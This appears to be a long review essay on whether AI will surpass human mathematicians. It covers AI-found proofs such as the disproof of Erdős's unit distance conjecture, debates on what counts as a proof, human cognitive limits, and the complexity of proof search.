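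The number ab + 1 is a very good choice. When divided by ab + 1, the product ab leaves the same remainder as −1, so multiplying by −b undoes multiplying by a. The remainders of a, a², a³ and so on repeat in a cycle. Just before the cycle returns to 1, aⁿ has the same remainder as −b, so ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b. We can choose a large n that is also at this point in the cycle for b, so ab + 1 divides bⁿ + a too. The greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large n, so it must be a multiple of ab + 1. One step later in both cycles, aⁿ leaves remainder 1, so ab + 1 must divide 1 + b. This is possible only if a = 1, and by the same argument b = 1.

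Human readers can follow AlphaProof's idea, though they can't see where it came from. Other machine proofs are much harder to follow. Venkatesh describes one in which a program called OTTER shows that a single equation is enough to define a group, the standard structure for describing symmetry. The proof is only about thirty lines long, yet he prints the first three as a puzzle and asks readers whether they can get from each to the next. Splitting the steps into smaller ones would make each easier to follow, but it would also make the proof unmanageably long.

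### What counts as a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must, by definition, be intelligible and shareable, meaning that human mathematicians must be able to grasp its ideas and communicate them to one another. Their reason is that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, since readers can in principle check the argument themselves.

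Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation of why they work anyway is that somebody could, in principle, turn them into complete formal proofs, which makes formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to want a different ideal. By their definition, the Lean file for the Riemann hypothesis is not yet a proof.

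They are right that such a file requires trust. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted the proof is relying on the checking program, the computer and the people who ran it. But mathematicians already rely on one another for results outside their specialities, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. In Klainerman's own field, a proof about the stability of black holes is well over two thousand pages long, and few readers will ever check all of it alone.

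The definition also has an odd consequence. Suppose number theorists work out the idea behind the Lean file next year. Either the file becomes a proof without anyone changing a line, or their explanation is the first proof of something everyone already knew for certain. The definition doesn't exclude AI as such, since a person can check the Jacobian counterexample by hand and understand AlphaProof's Olympiad argument.

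### From finding a proof to absorbing it

Tao leaves the meaning of proof alone and explains why the work that follows the finding of one matters. He begins with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, and adds a stage each time he sees how the goal could go wrong:

1. Find a proof. Pursued by itself, this goal produces a lot of wrong ones, like the supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians have been getting by email for years.
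2. Verify it. A correct proof may still be one that nobody understands, including whoever prompted the AI.
3. Write it up clearly. Even a readable proof adds little to its field if nobody uses it.
4. Have other mathematicians digest and accept it, with the help of referees and journals. The result may still be in a clumsy form, cut off from related work.
5. Incorporate it into the standard theory.

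Mathematicians could get by with solving problems as their only explicit goal because solving a hard problem usually led to a new technique, then to students who knew how to use it, and eventually to textbooks. AI can break this connection by producing proofs faster than people can check, rewrite and absorb them, which Tao calls "proof indigestion". By August 2026, a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems had dozens of AI-generated submissions, and for a substantial number of them no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof. Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

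Tao deliberately assumes that AI will become very capable and asks what mathematicians should want from it, so his argument doesn't imply that AI will be bad at the later stages. He does think that incorporating results into the standard theory is the stage least open to optimisation by AI, because it needs slow and broad agreement among mathematicians, which human authors can't supply for themselves either. But a machine might learn to find the natural generality of a theorem, or a better proof.

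### AI's record beyond proofs in 2026

AI had achieved the most in exposition. The referees in First Proof graded the writing as well as the mathematics, and the solutions they accepted needed at most minor revisions.

*The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics, but it also gives two more examples of AI's ability. Ronnie Cheng had completed a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and before releasing it he tested an AI system called Danus on the problem. Without access to the paper, Danus solved the problem and wrote a proof equivalent to Cheng's. The other example is the Jacobian counterexample, which is easy to verify but mysterious in origin. Tao posted an explanation of it on his blog and disclosed that he was reporting thoughts generated by AI. Weinreich objects that this reduces people to messengers. The explanation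 is impressive evidence of AI's ability, since one of the world's leading mathematicians thought it worth passing on, although he also had to ask for it and judge it.

Tao generally finds the grammar of AI exposition nearly flawless, but he says the writing often dwells on trivialities and rushes past the most interesting part of an argument, or even obscures it. It also often omits how a result relates to earlier work. Tao worries about too much polish as well. Human authors who struggled with a step usually leave some trace of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which helps readers see where to slow down.

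Other mathematicians describe similar problems. According to Klainerman, OpenAI's October release of hundreds of results included little explanation of the central new ideas. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes using AI to explain unfamiliar mathematics, suggest approaches and try to prove things, but finds that it still needs considerable supervision. Idrissi has two or three other models check any promising argument for mistakes, then reads it critically.

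There is much less evidence that AI can ask good questions. Litt reports that people were already telling OpenAI's Codex to pick conjectures, resolve them and check the work, which can produce several short papers a day. He fears that hardly anyone, including the nominal author, will read them. This practice shows that AI can select from existing conjectures, but not that it selects well or can pose interesting ones of its own. The evidence on definitions is even weaker. Writing in October, Klainerman did not think that any of AI's achievements had established that it could invent new concepts and theories.

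Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to have that ability within a few years, and to produce new conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman, who reports the prediction, calls it irresponsible. He argues that AI learns from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that first produced a concept, and he asks what score a machine could have maximised to discover calculus. The argument about texts would also rule out AI learning to find proofs, since published proofs leave out the thinking too, but AlphaProof learned to find them by trial and error. The question about the score is a better objection, and Hilton's training loop does not resolve it.

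Runge's horizon suggests a partial answer. One could give a machine a new definition and measure how fruitful it is by how many other theorems the machine becomes more likely to prove, or can prove with less computing. Runge wants to use such measurements to credit mathematicians for their contributions, but a developer could also use them to train a system. The training would probably be expensive, and Venkatesh's comparison with AlphaProof suggests another difficulty. Working with primes saves people effort because of how they think and what they learned at school. A concept that saves a machine effort might not help people. AI could therefore become very good at building theories for its own use while people went on preferring their own.

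### Whether understanding is a different question

If mathematics is by definition something that people understand, no machine could surpass them at it. No evidence about AI could refute this view, but the view also doesn't contradict a forecast about finding proofs. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks that AI has overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of mental endeavours. De Toffoli and Duede call the same event an empty triumph. They could agree with Yates about everything that happened and still disagree about whether AI has surpassed humans at mathematics.

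Evidence bears on the dispute if the question is whether people or AI are better at helping people understand mathematics. Hilton assumes, for the sake of argument, that within a decade or so AI will be vastly better than people at every mathematical task, including explaining mathematics to humans. In that case, anyone who shared Thurston's aim would have good reason to want AI's help. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász makes a similar argument in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the goal should be more public knowledge and understanding, whether it comes from people, AI or both.

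Weinreich replies that people understand best what they have written up themselves, so an AI that solves the problems and writes up the solutions deprives them of that way to learn. Litt partly agrees. He told Epoch AI that even a model better than him in every respect would help him understand his subject only a little, because he would still have to play with the objects himself. But people don't need unsolved problems to learn. Students get most of their understanding from questions with known answers, and Litt says that even the thrill of proving something doesn't require an open problem.

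Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that people can decide which mathematics is interesting and worth doing, much as a client decides what an architect should build. This role doesn't depend on people being better than AI at anything, so they could keep it even if AI became better at judging which questions will be fruitful.

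## Is the human mind badly suited to mathematics?

Jacobs gives three reasons to think that humans are bad at mathematics: they took a very long time to start a civilisation, physics allows far better brains than theirs, and evolution never selected them for mathematical ability. The evidence for the claim about evolution is good, but the late start of civilisation is much weaker evidence than he thinks. Even where he is right, he needs further argument to show that the origins of the human brain limit what trained mathematicians can do.

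### Why civilisation started so late

*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Jacobs's explanation is that a barely capable species needs a lucky combination of circumstances.

People took up farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, all within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. If luck alone had determined when each population started, the dates should be much further apart. They were probably all responding to the same change, most likely a warmer, steadier climate. A much cleverer species might have farmed during the ice age, but the delay by itself isn't evidence of that.

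Culture may also explain some of the delay. Many societies have done without exact numbers. As Núñez reports in *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (2017), a survey of 189 Aboriginal Australian languages found that 139 had no number words beyond three or four. When researchers showed up to fifteen dots to speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language, the speakers used consistent words only for the smallest quantities and words like "some" and "many" for the rest. *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* adds that systems of arithmetic have rarely developed in human history.

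A population can therefore have brains capable of learning calculus and still go tens of thousands of years without a word for seven. The late start of civilisation reflects how long groups took to invent such tools and pass them on, so it is a poor guide to what a person can do after learning to use them. Jacobs's imaginary five-year-olds on Mars would be slow to build a civilisation partly because they would have no teachers.

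### Whether faster neurons would help

Jacobs is right that transistors are faster than neurons. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fires a few times a second on average, while a transistor can switch billions of times. But the speed of single neurons doesn't seem to limit human thought. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that one cortical neuron transmits about ten bits per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They estimate that a whole person, with around a hundred billion neurons, also gets through about ten bits per second. They reject the common explanation that neurons are too noisy or unreliable for the brain to do better.

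A brain that ran a hundred times faster would have a great advantage, since it could do ten years of work in about five weeks. But extra speed makes little difference to a search in which the possibilities multiply at every step. Suppose a searcher can try a trillion sequences in the time available. With ten options at each step, it can explore every sequence of 12 steps. A searcher a billion times faster could explore every sequence of 21 steps. One that stayed at the original speed but could narrow each choice to two options would get to almost 40. Good judgement about what to try can therefore help more than a billionfold increase in speed, and we can't tell from the physics of neurons and transistors whether humans or machines have better judgement.

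### What evolution provided

Babies have some sense of quantity before anyone teaches them. Within days of birth they can tell two objects from three, and at six months they can tell 8 from 16 but not 8 from 12. Like many other animals, they are accurate up to about three or four objects, and beyond that they can tell two groups apart only when one is much bigger. This is roughly what we would expect from natural selection. *The Evolutionary and Developmental Foundations of Mathematics* points out that an animal gains from telling a tree with ten pieces of fruit from one with six, but gains little from telling 24 pieces from 28.

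Researchers disagree about whether this ability has anything to do with numbers. The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks advanced mathematics grows out of ancient intuitions of number and space. Núñez replies that seven is a number because it is exactly one more than six, has a symbol and can be added to other numbers. Babies and wild animals, he says, show no sign of treating quantities this way. He compares arithmetic to snowboarding, which relies on an evolved sense of balance, though nobody would call a toddler's balance an early form of snowboarding.

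Nieder, in *Number Faculty Is Rooted in Our Biological Heritage*, thinks this underrates biology. Evolved traits often take on new functions, and he argues that brain circuits for judging quantity did so when people invented number symbols. His evidence is that some neurons in monkeys respond to particular quantities even without training, and that people with damage to the corresponding brain areas have trouble counting and calculating.

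Each side has some evidence from other cultures. *Universal and uniquely human factors in spontaneous number perception* describes tests on monkeys, American children and adults, and the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia. All of them tended to notice the number of objects even when they could have gone by something else, such as size, and this tendency was stronger in more educated people. Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012), in *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, tested the idea that everyone naturally pictures numbers along a line. Unschooled Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea had exact number concepts, but when asked to place numbers on a line they used only its two ends.

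Jacobs's premise holds whichever side is right. Neither Dehaene nor Núñez thinks natural selection favoured people who could prove theorems. They disagree about how much of the foundation is inherited, but both think the rest had to come from culture.

### What mathematicians' brains do

If mathematics does reuse older brain circuits, researchers should be able to see which ones. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally well-educated people from other fields. Participants heard short statements and had four seconds to judge each as true, false or meaningless. Some statements came from higher mathematics, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant", and others were about history or nature. The mathematicians got about 64% right on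 both kinds. The non-mathematicians did equally well on general knowledge but got only 37% of the mathematics right, when guessing would have given 33%.

In the mathematicians, algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated the same network of areas on both sides of the brain. Simple sums and the sight of numerals also activated these areas in both groups. These areas had almost no overlap with those that process language. The result fits Dehaene's theory well, though it doesn't show what causes what. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari says that learning arithmetic might lay the foundation for higher mathematics, or becoming a mathematician might change how a person does arithmetic. He suggests teaching advanced mathematics to beginners and watching what changes.

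The experiment also can't show whether the borrowed circuits do mathematics well. Judging a statement in four seconds is very different from working on a proof for months, and a brain scan shows where activity occurs but not how good the resulting ideas are.

The example of reading shows that people aren't necessarily bad at a skill just because evolution didn't select for it. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so evolution has had little chance to adapt the brain to it. Readers use visual circuits that evolved for other purposes. Yet people take in written English at 28 to 45 bits per second, which is among the highest rates Zheng and Meister list for any human activity. Showing that people are bad at mathematics therefore requires evidence about how they actually do it.

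### One thought at a time

The best evidence that the human mind is badly suited to mathematics is how little people can think about at once. Psychologists usually estimate that working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about, has room for only about four items. Multiplying 47 by 86 is easy on paper but hard in one's head, because one has to remember that 40 × 86 is 3,440 while working out that 7 × 86 is 602.

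Experts get around the limit by grouping information into larger units. An expert typist can type 120 words a minute in English but slows down drastically when the letters are random, because there are no familiar words to treat as units. Mathematical definitions help in a similar way. A mathematician who thinks of a set of symmetries as a "group" can stop thinking about the separate conditions that make it one and think about something else. This works best where somebody has already found the right definition. In unfamiliar areas, mathematicians have to keep track of the separate pieces again.

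Zheng and Meister's estimate of ten bits per second seems to show a much more severe limit. They arrive at it by asking how many different things a person could have done in a given time. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 2²²⁶ orders, so memorising the order takes 226 bits. A world champion did it in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. Typing English and playing the video game *StarCraft* professionally both come to about 10 bits per second, and memorising binary digits to about 5. By contrast, the light-sensitive cells in one eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits per second. According to Zimmer (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out unconscious processing but accepted it for conscious tasks.

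Even so, the figure doesn't measure mathematical ability. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes per second. It ignores how much work went into the answer. Somebody who thinks for a year and then correctly announces that a conjecture is false has removed one bit, and so has a supercomputer that runs for a year and prints the same answer.

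Zheng and Meister's observation that conscious thought follows one line at a time is more relevant. The eyes and ears, by contrast, process thousands of signals in parallel. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering them all together would be a huge advantage. The earliest brains steered animals towards food, and an animal can only be in one place and go one way at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought may have inherited that design. If so, Jacobs is right that evolution left people with a handicap in searching for proofs, but this explanation is still a hypothesis.

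### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point forms one pair with the neighbour to its right and another with the one above.

A grid can do better if its spacing is smaller. Take a grid whose squares have sides of length 1, and look for pairs of points at distance 5. From any point one can go 5 steps straight along the grid in four directions, or 3 steps one way and 4 at right angles to it, which by Pythagoras' theorem also covers a distance of 5. That gives 12 neighbours at distance 5, or about 6n pairs. Shrinking the whole grid to a fifth of its size turns every 5 into a 1. By choosing distances that occur in more and more directions as the grid grows, Erdős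 got at least

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a positive constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent gets closer and closer to 1. Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement. The best proven upper limit was much higher, at a constant times n^(4/3), and had not improved since 1984.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) then published a shorter version of the proof, together with their separate reflections, in *Remarks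 on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. In his, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

The construction replaces the square grid with points from a larger number system. The points of a square grid are the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Larger systems also include irrational numbers such as √5 and √13. The degree of a system is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its members, and a system of high degree behaves like a grid in a space of many dimensions. Projecting part of that grid onto the plane gives a set of points. In suitable systems, many steps between grid points have a length of exactly 1 after the projection.

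Raising the degree multiplies both the number of points and the number of such steps. As an invented example, suppose each increase multiplies the points by 1,000 and each point's unit-distance neighbours by 2. After f increases there are n = 1,000^f points with 2^f neighbours each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 neighbours, and the number of pairs is roughly n^1.1. The exponent stays above 1 however large n gets. The real exponent is much closer to 1. It is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the simplified proof, and Will Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) soon raised it to about 1.014.

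### Why people missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős's problems, thinks the discovery required an unlikely combination. In Alon and colleagues' collection he lists four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet:

- spend a lot of time on the problem
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture
- think that other number systems were worth exploring at length
- know enough class field theory, an advanced part of number theory, to see that existing results could complete the argument.

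Plenty of people met the condition about time. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, believes that everybody in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But most of them believed the conjecture, as Erdős had, so they looked for a proof. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture, partly because Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved a closely related conjecture that this one would have implied.

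Those who did try other number systems had little reason to continue. Sawin explains that the natural approach is to choose one system and take more and more points from it. This gives exactly Erdős's original bound, whichever system one chooses, so nothing suggests that a sequence of different systems would do better. The bound improves only if the degree keeps rising while the points stay within a region of fixed size.

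Jacob Tsimerman came closest. He worked briefly on a counterexample, using a family of systems whose degree stayed below a fixed limit. He thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It requires choosing the size of the region, which prime numbers to use and how they should behave in each system, and these choices affect one another. One would expect a mind that has a small working memory and follows one line of thought at a time to find this difficult. Tsimerman suggests that AI may have an advantage because it can explore such constructions for longer without being overwhelmed.

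Most of the people with the right knowledge had never worked on the problem. Daniel Litt had little experience with it, but he checked the proof because he was familiar with the infinite sequences of number systems it uses, which go back to work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, two other number theorists in the collection, had not heard of the problem.

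The model met all four of Bloom's conditions. Shankar read a record of its reasoning and found that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it had the crucial one. 南 (2026), in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, reports that even the abridged reasoning is more than 75,000 words long. A fast typist could copy it out in under eleven hours. If the full record is not vastly longer, the number of ideas the model tried was within human reach, and its advantage came more from which ideas it tried and from persisting with them.

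### Could the right people have found it?

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier and got them to spend as much time looking for a counterexample as they later spent on the AI's solution, they would have found one. But she adds that nobody had a reason to assemble them, and that they might not have agreed to work on it.

There is no way to test this, and her imagined experts have an advantage. They are asked for a counterexample, so they know that the conjecture may well be false, which most people who worked on it didn't suspect. Tsimerman had the relevant knowledge and looked for a counterexample but didn't find one, though he didn't spend long on it. But people improved the result very quickly once they had seen it. Sawin noticed that the construction could use a single prime number where the model had used many, and then found his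 much better exponent.

If Wood is right, the failure had more to do with how mathematicians divide their work than with how well they can think. That counts against Jacobs's claim that people are stupid, but some human limits remain. Mathematicians specialise because they learn slowly. Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who absorbed information at a memory champion's rate, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. No one can know all of mathematics, so combining two distant parts of it requires the right people to meet and realise they have something to discuss, whereas a single model can have read the literature on both.

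One success can't show how often this happens. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (August 2026) described Erdős's problems as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes. These problems may be unusually likely to be solvable by cleverly combining known ideas. Litt says that famous problems in his field more often seem to need new theory.

### Mathematics made to fit people

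A more basic objection is that mathematics can't be badly suited to human minds because human minds made it. People chose definitions they could remember, asked questions they found interesting and developed methods they could use. Akshay Venkatesh's preference for prime numbers in the Olympiad problem is a small example. Over centuries, teachers and textbook authors have also replaced difficult proofs with ones that are easier to follow.

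The objection is right about mathematics as people teach it, but it applies less well to open problems. When a question suits human minds, somebody usually answers it, so the questions that stay open for decades are disproportionately ones that don't suit them or that nobody has thought worth the effort. Judging human ability only from textbooks or only from famous open problems would therefore be misleading, with the estimate too high in the first case and too low in the second.

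A good fit between the human mind and mathematics also doesn't guarantee that people will stay ahead. People invented chess for people to play, and computers are much better at it. The unit distance proof is another example. Shankar calls it a very "human" proof, and it relies on theories that people developed for their own purposes. The model was able to use those theories without having helped develop them.

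Minds also adapt to mathematics. The Yupno adults' unfamiliarity with the number line suggests that schoolchildren have to learn it, even though it later seems obvious. Núñez describes a brain-imaging study in which native speakers of Chinese and English showed different patterns of brain activity while doing the same simple sums with the same numerals. How well a mind suits mathematics depends partly on its education, so we can't judge it from evolution alone.

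### Writing and teaching

Every mathematician relies on tools and schooling as well as their brain. Archaeologists are still trying to work out when people first used objects to store information, and *Identifying potential palaeolithic artificial memory systems via Spatial statistics* treats these objects as a possible step towards counting. Writing intermediate results on paper makes long multiplication easy. Schools matter just as much, and *Counting on the mental number line to make a move* attributes adults' high levels of mathematical skill to knowledge passed on by education systems.

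These aids make Jacobs's evolutionary argument much weaker as an account of what people can achieve. A working memory of four items limits someone with a notebook, a library and colleagues much less than someone working entirely in their head. But the unit distance problem shows that preserving ideas in writing isn't enough to connect them. The work of Golod and Shafarevich and Erdős's grid had both been in libraries for decades, and someone still had to think of them together.

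### Learning from less

People learn mathematics from very few examples. Developers now train leading language models on more than a trillion words. At Zheng and Meister's rates of five letters per word and one bit per letter, a trillion words contain about 600 gigabytes of information, more than 150 times their upper limit for what a person acquires in a lifetime. Evolution gives people a head start, but the human genome holds less than 1 gigabyte. Measured by how little information it needs to learn, the human brain is far better designed than any language model.

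That is a serious problem for Jacobs's claim that people are badly designed, but a smaller one for his forecast. A student who learns from ten examples is more impressive than one who needs ten thousand, but the second may still end up better if ten thousand are available. The human advantage should matter most where examples are scarce, as when someone has just invented a theory and only a few papers about it exist. Litt had this situation in mind when he doubted that models could become familiar with new objects as people do.

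### When machines pass a low bar

Even if all three premises are true and people are very bad at mathematics, one can't work out from this when machines will become better. Computers in the 1940s could already process more than ten bits per second and keep more than four items in memory. By about 2000, an ordinary hard disk could hold more than the 4 gigabytes that Zheng and Meister allow for a lifetime's learning. If these human limits determined the date, machines should have overtaken mathematicians long before GPT-4, which Jacobs himself thought incapable of mathematics.

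## Is finding a proof like playing chess?

Jacobs's fourth premise is that although a proof involves many more possibilities than a game of chess, "its nature is the same". Both have exact rules, which make a finished proof easy to check but not necessarily easy to find.

### What exhaustive search can do

Jacobs is right that a program trying every string of symbols will eventually prove any provable statement. If a statement has no proof, the program never stops, and nobody watching it can tell whether it would find a proof if it ran longer. Running a second search for a disproof helps only when a disproof exists. Gödel showed that any consistent list of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a disproof, and both searches run for ever on those statements.

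No program can calculate, for every statement, how long to search for a proof before giving up. Suppose a program could convert the length of a statement into a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then try every string up to that length and, if none worked, report that the statement had no proof. This would settle mechanically whether any given statement is provable, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. The maximum does exist, as Lacerda (2014) explains in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*. There are only finitely many statements of a given length, each provable one has a shortest proof, and one of those proofs must be the longest.

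Some short statements have extremely long proofs. One example is "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols". Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. Assuming they never do, the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it, but that proof itself has at least a googolplex symbols.

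Yet the argument in the last paragraph took only a few lines, because it assumed that the axioms never prove a falsehood. Peano arithmetic can't prove this about itself, but a stronger system can. Gödel stated a general theorem of this kind in 1936. As *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) describes it, moving up one level, for example from statements about numbers to statements about sets of numbers, can shorten proofs by more than any computable function. Sometimes the best way to find a proof is to change the system instead of continuing to search, which a chess player can't do.

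### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Mathematicians mostly want proofs short enough to write down. In a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel (1956) asked how many steps the best possible machine would need, in the worst case, to determine whether a given formula has a proof n symbols long. Trying every string of n symbols takes exponentially many steps. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the example of n = 1,000 with only two possible symbols, which makes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. The universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can check them all.

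Gödel thought a far better method might exist, since clever methods had replaced trial and error in other problems. If the number of steps grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could completely replace the mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions except, he added in a footnote, for setting up the axioms. The mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

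The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Sudoku is in NP because a completed grid is easy to check, even if it was hard to fill in.

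Finding a proof of at most n symbols is in NP for the same reason. It is also NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Almost all specialists assume that P and NP are different, and therefore that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Buss confirmed in the 1990s that the number of steps Gödel's machine needs must grow at least in proportion to n, as Gödel had said. This is a very weak limit, since it leaves every growth rate between n and 2ⁿ open.

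Buss has a separate argument against Gödel's optimism. Its main premise is that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for humans and machines, even when they work together. If some of that difficulty lies in finding proofs of moderate length, there can't be a quick way to find them all. The premise is based on experience, and AI's successes in 2026 make it a little less secure. Still, a method that solves some chosen problems is very far from one that quickly finds every short proof.

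### Whether the limits matter in practice

Even simple parts of mathematics can be intractable. Presburger arithmetic consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, and an algorithm can settle every one of them. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin published a proof that any such algorithm needs more than

2^(2^(cn))

steps for some statements of length n, once n is large enough. Here c is a positive constant. If it were a tenth, a statement of 100 symbols could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸.

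Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, use results like this to argue that AI will not make open questions substantially easier to settle. They say that finding proofs is hard for computers for essentially the same reason as for people. If so, the theorems give neither computers nor people an advantage, because both face the same explosion of possibilities.

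The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees. He argues that mathematicians can see that their axioms are consistent, while a machine that reasons from those axioms can never prove that they are. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* lists some objections. People have been wrong about consistency, as the logician Gottlob Frege was about his own system. And if a machine may make occasional mistakes, as people do, Gödel's theorem doesn't restrict it in the way Penrose's argument requires.

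A better reason to doubt Dean and Naibo's conclusion is that the theorems describe the worst case, and mathematicians don't pick questions at random. Dean and Naibo take this possibility seriously and compare it to testing whether a number is prime, which is much easier for numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 because a special test exists for them. The questions that interest mathematicians could likewise be unusually easy, or unusually hard. Computers have now settled several high-profile open questions. Dean and Naibo knew of no such case in 2024, but wrote that one would be highly relevant to their argument.

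They also thought that AI's methods were refinements of brute force and could therefore settle only statements of a simple logical form, such as "there is an object with this property", where one example is enough. No single example could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Disproving the unit distance conjecture took an infinite sequence of ever larger sets of points. The worst-case theorems, though true, turned out to be a poor guide to at least some of the questions mathematicians care about.

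Nobody has fully explained why those questions are easier. *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (Azerbayev, 2022) describes a research programme that Gowers set up partly to find out. Mathematicians care about the few provable statements that are interesting and have proofs that give understanding, and Gowers wants to know why people can find those proofs at all. One plausible explanation is that people usually ask questions that arise from theories they already have, so the answer is often only a few ideas away. In *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), Gowers proposed to study how people shrink the search, in order to teach computers to do the same. He expected computers to surpass humans at finding proofs within a few decades.

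### A worked example

Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten options at each. Then there are 10⁵⁰ sequences to try. If a guide reduces the options to an average of 1.5 per step, about 6 × 10⁸ sequences remain, and a computer that tries a billion per second would try them all in under a second.

A proof of 500 steps, however, would still leave about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sequences, even with a much better guide that left an average of only 1.1 options per step. A guide would achieve roughly that average if it identified the right step six times out of seven and narrowed the choice to two the seventh time.

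Now suppose somebody supplies ten lemmas, or intermediate results, that divide the proof into ten stretches of 50 steps. With the same guide, each stretch takes about 117 tries, so the whole proof takes about 1,200.

| Proof | Options left per step | Sequences to try | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 10 | 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10³³ years |
| 50 steps | 1.5 | 6 × 10⁸ | Under a second |
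| 500 steps | 1.1 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 16,000 years |
| Ten known lemmas, 50 steps each | 1.1 | 1,200 | About a millionth of a second |
| Ten known lemmas, 50 steps each | 1.5 | 6 × 10⁹ | 6 seconds |

The computer finishes in six seconds with the mediocre guide and the right lemmas, but takes 16,000 years with the excellent guide if it lacks those lemmas. Lemmas save this much time because once the computer has proved one, it never has to reconsider the steps that led there, so the numbers of tries for the ten stretches add up instead of multiplying.

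But someone has to find the lemmas, and that is most of the work. Suppose each stage has 100 plausible candidates for the next lemma, a different 100 depending on the one before, and no one can tell which are useful until the proof is complete. There are then 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible sequences of ten lemmas, and the search is about as hopeless as it was without lemmas.

A program solved the Robbins problem after a person had worked out what it should look for. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations about "or" and "not" imply all the usual laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. Dean and Naibo explain that Steve Winker, working by hand, showed that the laws follow if the equations guarantee two elements x and y for which "x or y" equals x. In the 1990s William McCune's program EQP proved that they do, without any trained model to guide it.

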